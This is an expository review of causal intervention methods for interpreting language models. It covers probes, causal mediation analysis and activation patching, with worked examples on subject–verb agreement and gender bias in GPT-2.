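# Causal Interventions on Language Models: From Subject–Verb Agreement to Negation and Hypernymy

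## What does it mean for a model to use linguistic structure?

In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb must be "is", not "are", because a verb takes its form from its subject, here "key", even though the plural noun "cabinets" is closer. Linguists call this rule subject–verb agreement. An attractor is a noun, like "cabinets", that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Language models, programs that estimate which word is likely to fill a place in a text, mostly get such sentences right.

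Causal interventions are experiments on how a model arrives at an answer. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence, changes some of the numbers it computes before answering, lets the rest of the computation run, and checks whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Subject–verb agreement was an early test case. Researchers later tried the same approach on negation and on pairs of general and specific words, such as "animal" and "dog".

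Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, use almost the same sentence to contrast two ways of choosing a verb. A linear analysis matches the verb to the most recent noun and produces "are". A hierarchical analysis treats "to the cabinets" as a modifier inside a larger phrase headed by "key", and produces "is". Any number of words can separate the subject from its verb, so a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words cannot follow the rule in every case. Choosing "is" only suggests sensitivity to structure, because a model that always matched the verb to the first noun, or always preferred singular verbs, would choose it too.

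### The parts of a model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every item in its vocabulary. To test agreement, a researcher needs only two of those probabilities, the ones for "is" and "are".

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, which give each token position its own vector of numbers and update it repeatedly through a stack of layers. One run over a sentence, called a forward pass, produces one vector per layer at each position. These vectors are called activations, and a neuron here means a single coordinate of one of them. Each layer also contains attention heads, which carry information between positions. Only attention heads can bring information about "key" to the vector at "cabinets", from which a left-to-right model predicts the verb. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a final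 linear step that maps the vector from the last layer to a score for each possible next token. GPT-2 Small, one of the models that Finlayson and colleagues examined, has 12 layers, each with 768 neurons and 12 attention heads, for a total of 9,216 neurons at each position. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with 1,600 neurons and 25 heads, for a total of 76,800 neurons at each position. Some of the older studies instead used LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and carry a running state forward.

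Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats any of these networks as two parts divided at a chosen activation. The upstream part computes the activation from the input, and the downstream part turns the activation into an output. Whether the model uses a property depends on what the downstream part does with it.

A model's training determines what kind of output it produces. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words to its left, and BERT, another transformer, learned to fill in a hidden word from the context on both sides. Researchers can also fine-tune such a model by attaching a small classifier and continuing training on labelled examples, so that it assigns labels instead of predicting words. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studies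 a BERT model that labels pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from the other. Agreement is part of the task a word predictor learns, so an intervention should shift the odds between two verb forms. In a fine-tuned classifier, researchers can observe only the label, which depends on the added classifier and the further training as well as the original model.

### What a correct verb shows

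The usual behavioural test of grammar uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect so that only one is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) applied this kind of comparison to subject–verb agreement in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, using about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia.

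Their results show how little an overall score can mean. An LSTM that they trained specifically to guess the number of the coming verb erred in 0.83% of cases. A version that received nothing but the common nouns, in order, erred in only 4.2%, so about 95% of agreement in running text needs no grammar beyond a list of nouns. The difference appeared when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. There the full network erred in 6.5% of cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, while the nouns-only version erred in 46.4%. An LSTM trained simply to predict the next word did far worse than the specialised one, and fell below chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model, one of the best of its day, still chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. (Transformers have since done considerably better than LSTMs on tests of this kind.)

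Hard cases are rare in natural text and difficult to control. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, with every combination of singular and plural nouns. Their LSTM's accuracy was 94% on simple pairs such as "The author laughs/laugh", compared with 96% for human participants. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles", accuracy fell to 57% for the LSTM and 85% for humans.

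Accuracy averaged 50% on sentences such as "The authors that the minister likes laugh", where a whole clause separates the subject from its verb, but the errors were not random. The network was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% when the subject was plural and the noun in the clause was singular. Even in the simple pairs, accuracy ranged from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) reports the related finding that models inflect a verb more reliably when they assign it a high probability in that context. Scores on minimal pairs therefore depend partly on which verbs are tested.

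The method has since spread well beyond English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) gives a language-agnostic procedure for building minimal pairs, and *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) replaces the pair with three noun forms, only one of which fits the sentence.

A well-chosen pair can rule out a particular shortcut. In "The bankers knew the officer smiles", a model that agreed with the first noun would pick "smile", and Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right on 99% of such sentences. But tests can't rule out every conceivable shortcut, and even if a model passed them all, its mechanism would remain unknown. Researchers can't tell from the correct verb at which layer the model registers that "key" is singular, how that information reaches the verb's position, or whether the model uses the same neurons when the sentence is built differently.

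### Probes and their limits

One way to look inside a language model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from an activation. The researcher collects activations for many sentences, labels each one "singular subject" or "plural subject", trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The language model itself stays fixed. High accuracy is supposed to show that the activations contain the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019.

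A probe is itself trained, however, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict those tags. The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. On activations from ELMo, an LSTM-based language model, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, even though it is almost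 the same as the linear probe's.

Two papers criticise the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it forces a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, which is unlike language and rewards memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probing method that did well on random tags even though the paper's other tests had marked it as selective, and questions the assumption that a model's activations can contain nothing useful for a random labelling. This dispute is about how to measure what the activations contain. Even if everyone agreed that they contain grammatical number, the model might not use it.

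Networks seem to retain a good deal of information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects, so that subject number could not help with any decision. A probe could still read subject number from one of these networks with 78.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. After training on an equally large ordinary sample, the figure was 81.5%. Part of the explanation is that the networks started from pretrained word vectors, which already carried a good deal of linguistic information. But when the networks started from random vectors, the two figures were still nearly equal, at 68.8% and 69.1%.

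In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted properties from BERT's activations and measured the effect on word prediction. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, whereas deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deletion harmed word prediction. The phrase result shows only that the information went unused just before BERT's word-prediction step, and the researchers suggest that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

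A probe can also identify the wrong direction in activation space for a property that the model does use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear probes to read people's birth years from activations in the language model Llama-2-7B. Each probe defines a direction in activation space. They took the value along that direction from one person's activation, put it into another's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to match. The ordinary least-squares probe, which read birth years most accurately on the fitted data, left a squared error of 13.7 decades, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the year less accurately but reduced the error to 7.1.

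The arithmetic explains why. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of that direction with the birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty λ is zero, and a direction in which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a chance correlation. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in Gemma-2-9B with a probe for truthfulness. Deleting features that the probe shared with the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

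### A standard for use

Harding's condition for a model to use a property is counterfactual. If we reduced the information that an activation carries about the property and left the activation otherwise unchanged, the model should perform worse. Leaving the rest of the activation unchanged is the difficult part. In Harding's example, BERT has to complete "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If deleting information about number from an activation removes this preference, BERT may have been using that information. But if the deletion also scrambled what the activation carried about the sentence's structure, that damage could explain the result equally well.

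Replacing the model's internal value for a property is a more demanding and more informative test than deleting it. The output should change in a way that the experimenter has specified beforehand. For example, if the subject's number is changed from singular to plural after "The key to the cabinets", the model should now prefer "are". Let z be the property and g(z) the output that the hypothesis predicts for each value of z. Changing z to z′ inside the model should then move the output from g(z) to g(z′). Emneby and colleagues call this intervention faithfulness and score it by the average squared distance between the actual output and g(z′). General damage to a model can make the two verbs about equally likely, but it is much less likely to produce the plural verb whenever the new value is plural and the singular verb whenever it is singular.

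This standard helps to separate three claims that are easy to run together. To say that a model encodes number is to say that something can read number from its activations, and a probe with good controls can establish that. To say that a component affects the output is to say that changing the component changes the answer. The birth-year probe shows that encoding does not guarantee an effect. The reverse failure occurs too: when Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 randomly chosen directions from BERT's activations, word-prediction accuracy collapsed from 94.1% to 12.3%. Those directions plainly affected the output, but nobody would take them for the seat of any grammatical property. (Causal mediation analysis, the subject of the next section, is a way of measuring the effects of single components.)

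The claim that a model follows a particular algorithm is stronger than either. An algorithm has steps and intermediate results, and the model's activations must serve the same functions. The sentence-pair algorithm that Geiger and colleagues tested determines how two words are related, stores the answer, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". BERT implements this algorithm only if some activation stores that relation and BERT relies on that activation for its final label.

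For agreement, one candidate algorithm finds the subject, stores its number and inflects the verb to match. Another does the same with the first noun. In "The key to the cabinets", the subject is the first noun, so both algorithms predict that switching the stored number from singular to plural will switch the verb, and a successful experiment on that sentence cannot distinguish between them. An experiment on "The bankers knew the officer smiles" can, because the first-noun algorithm predicts that changing the stored number of "bankers" will change the form of "smile", while the subject algorithm predicts no change.

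## How does causal mediation analysis work?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Epidemiologists developed the method to study treatments and patients. In a language model, the cause is a change to the sentence, the outcome is the probability of a word such as "is" or "are", and the mediator is a component such as a neuron or an attention head.

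### From patients to networks

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. An ordinary trial, which compares treated with untreated patients, measures the drug's total effect but does not separate its direct effect from its effect through the aspirin.

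Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that adjusting for aspirin, for instance by comparing only patients who took the same amount, can give biased answers. Even a crossover trial, in which the same patients spend one period with the treatment and another without it, cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

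Robins and Greenland defined a direct effect as the effect of taking the drug while the mediator stays at the level it would have had without the drug. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin, the mediator, as they would have taken with the drug. A year earlier, Pearl had thought indirect effects had no operational meaning, because holding variables fixed cannot block the direct path from drug to disease.

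Both definitions combine two situations that can't both happen to the same patient. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, a doctor would have to treat that patient, who would then no longer be untreated. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities cross-world counterfactuals and propose avoiding them by splitting the treatment into components that researchers could give separately in a future trial.

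This obstacle doesn't arise in a neural network, because a researcher can run the same sentence twice with different interventions, and the first run doesn't affect the second. The researcher can also store a neuron's value from one run and insert it into another, which is equivalent to giving an untreated patient exactly the aspirin they would have taken if treated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, when they brought mediation analysis to language models. Because both operations are possible, researchers can compute the effects for a given model and sentence exactly, without estimating them from other sentences.

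### The three effects

Take "The key to the cabinets" as the base input, the sentence that the model is processing, and "The keys to the cabinets" as the source input, from which the replacement activation comes. Let y be the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is". Write b for the base input, s for the source input, and m(b) and m(s) for the values that the chosen component takes on each. Then y(b, m(s)) is the ratio when the model processes the base input but the component has its value from the source input. In the form that Vig and colleagues use, the effects are:

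Total effect = y(s, m(s)) / y(b, m(b)) − 1

Natural direct effect = y(s, m(b)) / y(b, m(b)) − 1

Natural indirect effect = y(b, m(s)) / y(b, m(b)) − 1

The total effect is the relative change in the ratio when the subject becomes plural. The natural direct effect is the change when the subject becomes plural but the component keeps its value from the singular sentence. The natural indirect effect is the change when the subject stays singular but the component takes its value from the plural sentence. Researchers average each effect over many sentences.

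To measure the total and indirect effects of one component, a researcher would:

1. Run the base input and record the probabilities of the two verb forms.
2. Run the source input, record the same probabilities and store the component's activation.
3. Start the base input again and overwrite the component's activation with the stored one.
4. Let the model finish the run, so that it recomputes everything downstream from the copied value.
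5. Compare the probabilities from this run with those from the first.

The direct effect takes one more run, on the source input with the component held at its base value.

### A worked example

Suppose that after the singular subject the model gives "are" a probability of 0.01 and "is" a probability of 0.20, a ratio of 0.05. After the plural subject the ratio is 9. Copying one neuron from the plural run into the singular run raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.06, and holding that neuron at its singular value during the plural run lowers the ratio from 9 to 7.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

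| Sentence | Neuron's value comes from | p(are) / p(is) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Singular | Plural | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| Plural | Singular | 7.5 | 2.01 |
| Plural | Plural | 9 | 2.20 |

The total effect is 9/0.05 − 1 = 179, the natural indirect effect is 0.06/0.05 − 1 = 0.2, and the natural direct effect is 7.5/0.05 − 1 = 149. The neuron affects the choice of verb, but its effect is far too small to reverse the preference for "is".

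The direct and indirect effects sum to 149.2, which is 29.8 less than the total effect, even though the neuron multiplies the ratio by 1.2 in both sentences. This adds 0.01 to the ratio in the singular sentence and 1.5 in the plural sentence. Dividing these additions by the base ratio of 0.05 gives 0.2 and 30, which differ by the missing 29.8.

The same thing happens when a researcher adds up the effects of many neurons. If 28 neurons each independently multiply the ratio by 1.2, copying all of them multiplies it by about 165, a joint effect of 164. The sum of their separate effects is only 28 × 0.2 = 5.6. The joint effect can therefore be much larger than the sum even when no neuron depends on any other.

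A single extreme prompt can also distort an average over prompts. Suppose that nine prompts each have a total effect of 179, and that in a tenth the wrong verb form is so improbable relative to "is" that the base ratio is 0.0005. If the plural ratio is again 9, the tenth prompt has an effect of 17,999 and the average rises to 1,961. This average is far from the effect for any of the ten prompts because it reflects how close to zero the wrong verb form's probability was in one of them.

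Taking logarithms helps with both problems. An effect becomes a difference between two logarithms, so factors that multiply become terms that add. The neuron's indirect effect is then 0.18 and the direct effect 5.01, which add up to the total effect of 5.19. The average log effect over the ten prompts is 5.65, equivalent to multiplying the ratio by about 285, so the extreme prompt still counts but no longer dominates the average.

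The log ratio also has a simple meaning inside the model. The model turns its final score for a word w, the logit, into a probability by

p(w) = exp(logit of w) / Z,

where Z is the same for all words. When we divide p(are) by p(is), Z cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is exactly the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Researchers call this the logit difference.

### When the effects still do not add up

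Taking logarithms cannot remove a real dependence between a component and the rest of the model. Pearl gives the example of a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does not help either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, and the treated patient's recovery comes entirely from combining the two.

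With effects measured as plain differences, which is how Pearl defined them, the part due to the combination is

interaction = y(s, m(s)) − y(s, m(b)) − y(b, m(s)) + y(b, m(b)),

and the total effect always equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect plus this interaction. Here y can be the ratio, its logarithm or any other outcome. For the invented neuron the interaction is 1.49 in the ratio and zero in its logarithm.

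Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the size of the interaction depends on how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the activations that bypass the component, and how sharply the function from activations to outcome curves over that range. If the function is linear there, the interaction is zero. Transformers always have a bypass because each layer adds its output to a running vector that also carries earlier information past the layer.

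Because of the interaction, the direction of copying matters. Copying a plural activation into a singular run measures the component's effect while the rest of the model processes a singular sentence, and copying the singular activation into the plural run measures it while the rest processes a plural one. The invented neuron's effect is a factor of 1.2 in both directions, but a real neuron's effect may differ between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case in which an output appears only if two components, A and B, are both active. Switching on A alone changes nothing in a run where both are inactive, but switching off A alone removes the output in a run where both are active.

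Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effects in each direction and compared the rankings. The two rankings were almost identical for subject–verb agreement (rank correlation 0.996), probably because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the number of one noun. The correlation was 0.603 for gender bias. It was 0.15 for a task in which GPT-2 Medium had to work out which of two people received an object, with replacement sentences that changed all the names.

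### The gender-bias study

Vig and colleagues applied the method to stereotypes about professions. Given "The nurse said that", a language model may assign a higher probability to "she" than to "he". They used p(he)/p(she) as the outcome and replaced "nurse" with "man" to create the source input. For professions stereotyped as male, they used "woman" and reversed the ratio. In their example, the ratio rose from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 93. The full set combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, for 2,873 prompts.

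Average total effects in five versions of GPT-2 ranged from 97 to 225. A copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights had an average of 0.12, so training had produced nearly all of the effect. But results varied widely by template, with p(he)/p(she) after "man" ranging from 3.0 to 55.4. The researchers said they divided by the base ratio because of this kind of variation, but dividing makes the average sensitive to prompts whose base ratio is very small.

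They then copied neurons at the position of the profession word. In GPT-2 Small, copying about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of copying all of them, and 57% of those were in the word embeddings (the vectors with which the model first represents each word) or the first layer above. Copying every embedding neuron at that position amounts to replacing "nurse" with "man", so the embeddings must transmit the whole effect. The concentration of neurons at the bottom of the network therefore does not show that the model works out the gender of the pronoun there.

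In GPT-2 Small, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while copying all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons compound one another's effects. But the example of the 28 invented neurons shows that the ratio scale alone can produce such a gap, so these figures do not establish that any neuron's influence depends on the others.

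A second experiment tested attention weights, which set how much the pronoun's position draws on each earlier word. In the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the stereotypical continuation is "was caring" and the anti-stereotypical one is "was screaming". The researchers replaced "she" with "he" in the source input and copied the resulting attention weights into the run on the original prompt. Copying the weights of ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, mostly in the middle layers, had the same effect as copying those of all 144.

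Total effects were far smaller in the attention-head experiment, at 0.25 in GPT-2 Small and 1.05 in GPT-2 XL. These figures exclude every example with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. With all examples included, they fall to 0.12 and 0.66. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed by at most 11.3% from the effect of copying all the heads together. Vig and colleagues inferred that heads work more independently than neurons do. That may be right, but small effects add up almost correctly even on a ratio scale. For example, multiplying two factors of 1.05 gives an increase of 0.1025, while adding their separate increases gives 0.10. The contrast between heads and neurons could therefore partly reflect the difference in effect size between the two experiments.

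The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the network has so many nonlinear steps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near match to the source input, which changed a single pronoun and so shifted the activations only slightly.

### Activation patching

Many later papers use the same operation under the name activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs and classify it as a variant of causal mediation analysis. A "clean" run supplies the activations, a "corrupted" run provides the baseline, and a patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with one clean activation inserted. In the terms used above, the clean prompt is the source input and the corrupted prompt is the base input. (Some authors copy the other way, and then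 the clean prompt is the base input.)

Their usual score is

(logit difference in patched run − logit difference in corrupted run) / (logit difference in clean run − logit difference in corrupted run),

which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, both on the log scale. It is 0 if the copied activation changes nothing and 1 if it moves the output all the way to that of the clean run. The invented neuron scores 0.18/5.19, or about 0.035. An interchange intervention copies activations in the same way and compares the result with the prediction of an explicit algorithm.

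The procedure is exact, but the answer depends on choices that the researcher has to make.

Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the source input and the original input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where a model processes the landmark, while activations from the Italian version of the sentence help locate where it detects the language. For agreement, if the original input is "The key to the cabinets", the source "The keys to the cabinets" changes only the subject's number. "The dogs near the cabinets" would also change the meaning of the noun and the preposition.

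Some researchers have instead disrupted the baseline prompt by adding random noise to its word embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping one landmark for another in GPT-2 XL. At their peak, the middle layers looked two to five times as important for recalling facts with noise as with the swap. They recommend the swap because noise can put the network into states it never encountered in training.

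The component a researcher copies can be a single neuron, an attention head's output, a layer's whole vector at one position, or several layers together. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, organises the field of interpretability by this choice and by how researchers search among the candidates. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units and then moving to smaller ones. Large units can show effects that no single part has. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of adjacent layers, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

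The effect of copying a vector from one input to the other depends on the token position, so a result for one position is weak evidence about the others. In "The key to the cabinets", the embedding of "key" differs between the two inputs, while the embedding of "cabinets" is identical. Copying the embedding at "key" therefore reproduces the total effect, and copying it at "cabinets" has no effect. Higher in the network, attention heads may have moved number information to "cabinets", so copying the vector there can change the verb.

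**Outcome measure.** Measuring only the probability of the correct word can miss components that work against it. Zhang and Nanda give a case in which the baseline probability was 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. Using probability, they failed to detect an attention head known to hurt performance, but they found it using the logit difference. The logit difference also doesn't change when a component raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally. This is useful for studying agreement, because such a component may only signal that a verb is coming. The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. In the landmark experiments, the last word-piece of the landmark's name had 4.3 times the effect of the middle pieces when measured by probability, but 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

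Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to subject–verb agreement, keeping the ratio but switching the subject between singular and plural. Their total effect is the same whichever sentence of a pair is the base input. In the worked example, starting from the plural sentence means tracking p(is)/p(are), which rises from 1/9 to 20, again a factor of 180. The total effect therefore combines the model's preference for the correct verb in both sentences, and their averages give the most weight to pairs where that preference is most extreme.

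## Which neurons carry subject–verb agreement in GPT-2?

Finlayson and colleagues found that copying a single neuron's value from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, shifts GPT-2's choice of verb. The layers where this works best depend on whether words separate the subject from the verb, so they inferred that GPT-2 has two separate mechanisms for agreement. But much of the difference probably comes from where in the sentence they replaced the values, which weakens that inference. The models they studied date from around 2019 and are far smaller than current ones.

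### The sentences and the models

The researchers generated sentence beginnings from templates instead of taking them from natural text, so that the models could not rely on word combinations from training. They used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each.

| Structure | Example, with the correct verb | Last word before the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | athlete (the subject) |
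| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | lawyers (the subject) |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | gently |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | deliberately |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | cars |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | love |

Three of the structures contain a second noun, such as "cars", which the researchers made singular in some tests and plural in others. Their swap-number intervention changes only the number of the subject. For example, "The mother behind the cars" becomes "The mothers behind the cars".

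The researchers tested five sizes of GPT-2, from DistilGPT-2 with 6 layers to GPT-2 XL with 48, and two other transformers. Like GPT-2, Transformer-XL predicts each word from the words to its left, but it can use much longer text. XLNet learned to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders. As a control, the researchers repeated the measurements on GPT-2 with random weights.

### How strongly the models prefer the right verb

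Besides the total effect, Finlayson and colleagues report a grammaticality margin G, the probability of the correct verb form divided by that of the incorrect one. The two measures are closely related:

total effect = G(singular subject) × G(plural subject) − 1.

If the margin is 25 with a singular subject and 100 with a plural one, the total effect is 2,499.

When the subject came directly before the verb, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model. If the two margins were equal, each would be about 32 at the low end of that range and 71 at the high end. With random weights, the effects were close to zero. The gender-bias effects that Vig and colleagues measured were all below 250. Larger effects for agreement are unsurprising, since GPT-2's training directly rewards it for predicting the right verb form, but the ratio scale exaggerates the gap. In natural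 logarithms, 1,000 and 5,000 become 6.9 and 8.5, and the largest gender-bias effect becomes 5.4.

The researchers expected total effects to grow with model size, because larger models choose the correct verb more often, but they found no steady growth. Both results can hold because accuracy depends only on whether each margin is above 1, while the average total effect depends heavily on the largest margins. Suppose one model has margins of 20 on both sentences of all ten pairs in a test. It always chooses the correct verb, and its average total effect is 399. A second model has margins of 0.5 and 20 on nine pairs, and 300 on both sentences of the tenth. It chooses the wrong verb in nine of the twenty sentences, but its average total effect is 9,008. So larger models could still have a stronger preference for the correct verb on a typical sentence, even though the average total effect doesn't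 grow steadily with size.

Adverbs between the subject and the verb raised the total effect, most of all in DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Small. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which raises the probability of both verb forms, but more so for the correct one. To check, they plotted the probabilities of the two forms with no adverb, one adverb and two. Both forms became more probable, by amounts that looked similar on a logarithmic scale.

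But that result doesn't explain the rise, because the total effect depends only on ratios between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect forms. If an adverb raises the correct form from 0.02 to 0.10 and the incorrect form from 0.0004 to 0.002, the correct form gains far more probability, but the ratio stays at 50. In GPT-2 Medium, adverbs also had little effect on the average margins. A few prompts with extreme ratios could have produced the rise, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

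Prepositional phrases and relative clauses had the opposite effect. "Behind the cars" and "openly and deliberately" both put three words between subject and verb, but only the prepositional phrase clearly lowered the margins, so distance alone does not explain why agreement gets harder.

The lower total effect suggests that the subject's own number has less influence on the verb when a phrase containing another noun intervenes. If "cars" only raised the odds of a plural verb by the same factor whatever the subject, the total effect would not change. Doubling those odds, for example, would halve the margin after "mother" and double it after "mothers", leaving the product the same. The number of the intervening noun made little difference to the total effect across prepositional phrases. It mattered more across relative clauses, where total effects were higher for "The farmer that the parent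 loves" than for "The farmer that the parents love".

GPT-2 Medium had a larger margin for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model uses the plural verb as a default, as other researchers had found for LSTMs. This would make some sense in English, where present-tense verbs take an ending only in the third person singular. A default could produce the gap even if the model were equally sensitive to both kinds of subject. For example, if both margins would otherwise be 50, a constant twofold bias towards plural verbs would make them 25 for singular subjects and 100 for plural ones.

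The margin differed most between singular and plural subjects when a plural noun came before the subject. In prompts such as "The friends that the lawyer", where the subject is singular, the margin was much smaller than in simple agreement. With the plural subject "lawyers" it was much larger than in simple agreement, the only case in which an extra noun raised it. Both changes are consistent with "friends" pushing the model towards a plural verb even though it isn't the subject.

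### Effects of single neurons, layer by layer

To find where these preferences arise, the researchers measured the natural indirect effect of one neuron at a time, replacing its value on the original prompt with its value when the subject's number is swapped. They then averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer, which is about 51 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Medium and 80 in GPT-2 XL. Averaging over all neurons gave smaller effects but the same pattern across layers.

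When the subject came directly before the verb, the effects rose all the way up the network. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again, more notably, in the upper-middle layers, then fell steeply to zero in the last layers. This peak was also lower than when the two were adjacent. In the network with random weights, every structure gave a tiny peak at layer 0 and almost nothing above it, so the patterns in the trained models come from training.

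The effects of Transformer-XL's neurons followed the same two patterns across layers as GPT-2's. XLNet's followed only one, falling to zero in the final layer whether or not the subject and verb were adjacent, much as GPT-2's did when words separated them.

Finlayson and colleagues took the two shapes as evidence of two mechanisms, one for when the subject and verb are adjacent and one for when they are separated. They conjectured that XLNet has a single mechanism because training on many word orders kept it from developing two.

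They also found that larger versions of GPT-2 had lower peaks, spread over more layers, and concluded that larger models distribute agreement over more neurons. Larger models also have wider layers, which would lower the peaks somewhat in any case. Suppose a total effect of 2,000 is divided equally among all the coordinates of the subject's vector, so that each multiplies the ratio by the same factor. With 768 coordinates the factor is 1.0099, and with 1,600 it is 1.0048. Each neuron's effect is about half as large in the wider model, even though both models spread agreement evenly over the vector. Width does not explain why the peaks extend over more layers.

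### Does GPT-2 have two mechanisms?

The answer depends on which token's neurons Finlayson and colleagues replaced, which they never state. They followed the approach of Vig and colleagues, who replaced neurons at the word their intervention changed (the profession). The equivalent here would be the subject.

Their results also point to the subject. Layer 0 is the word embeddings, since they list seven layers, numbered 0 to 6, for DistilGPT-2, which has six. Swapping the subject's number changes no other word's embedding, so in sentences such as "The kids gently" the peak at layer 0 must come from neurons at the subject. The researchers also can't have replaced each neuron at every position at once, because that would include the last word, and the effects in the final layer would then hardly have been zero.

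GPT-2 predicts the verb from the vector at the last word of the prompt. In "The athlete", that word is the subject, and its final-layer vector directly determines the scores of "confuses" and "confuse". In "The kids gently", the last word is "gently", so a change to a neuron at "kids" can affect the verb only if attention heads in a later layer carry it to "gently". No layers follow the final one, so replacing a neuron at "kids" there cannot affect the verb. GPT-2's architecture therefore explains why final-layer effects are high for the first prompt and zero for the second, and this difference would appear even if GPT-2 had only one mechanism for agreement.

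GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in "The athlete" no earlier position depends on the subject. If the subject's whole vector, rather than one neuron, is copied from the run on "The athletes" at any layer, the rest of the computation becomes identical to that run. The effect therefore equals the total effect at every layer. The rise that Finlayson and colleagues observed means that single neurons have more influence in higher layers when changed alone, not that those layers hold more of the information about number.

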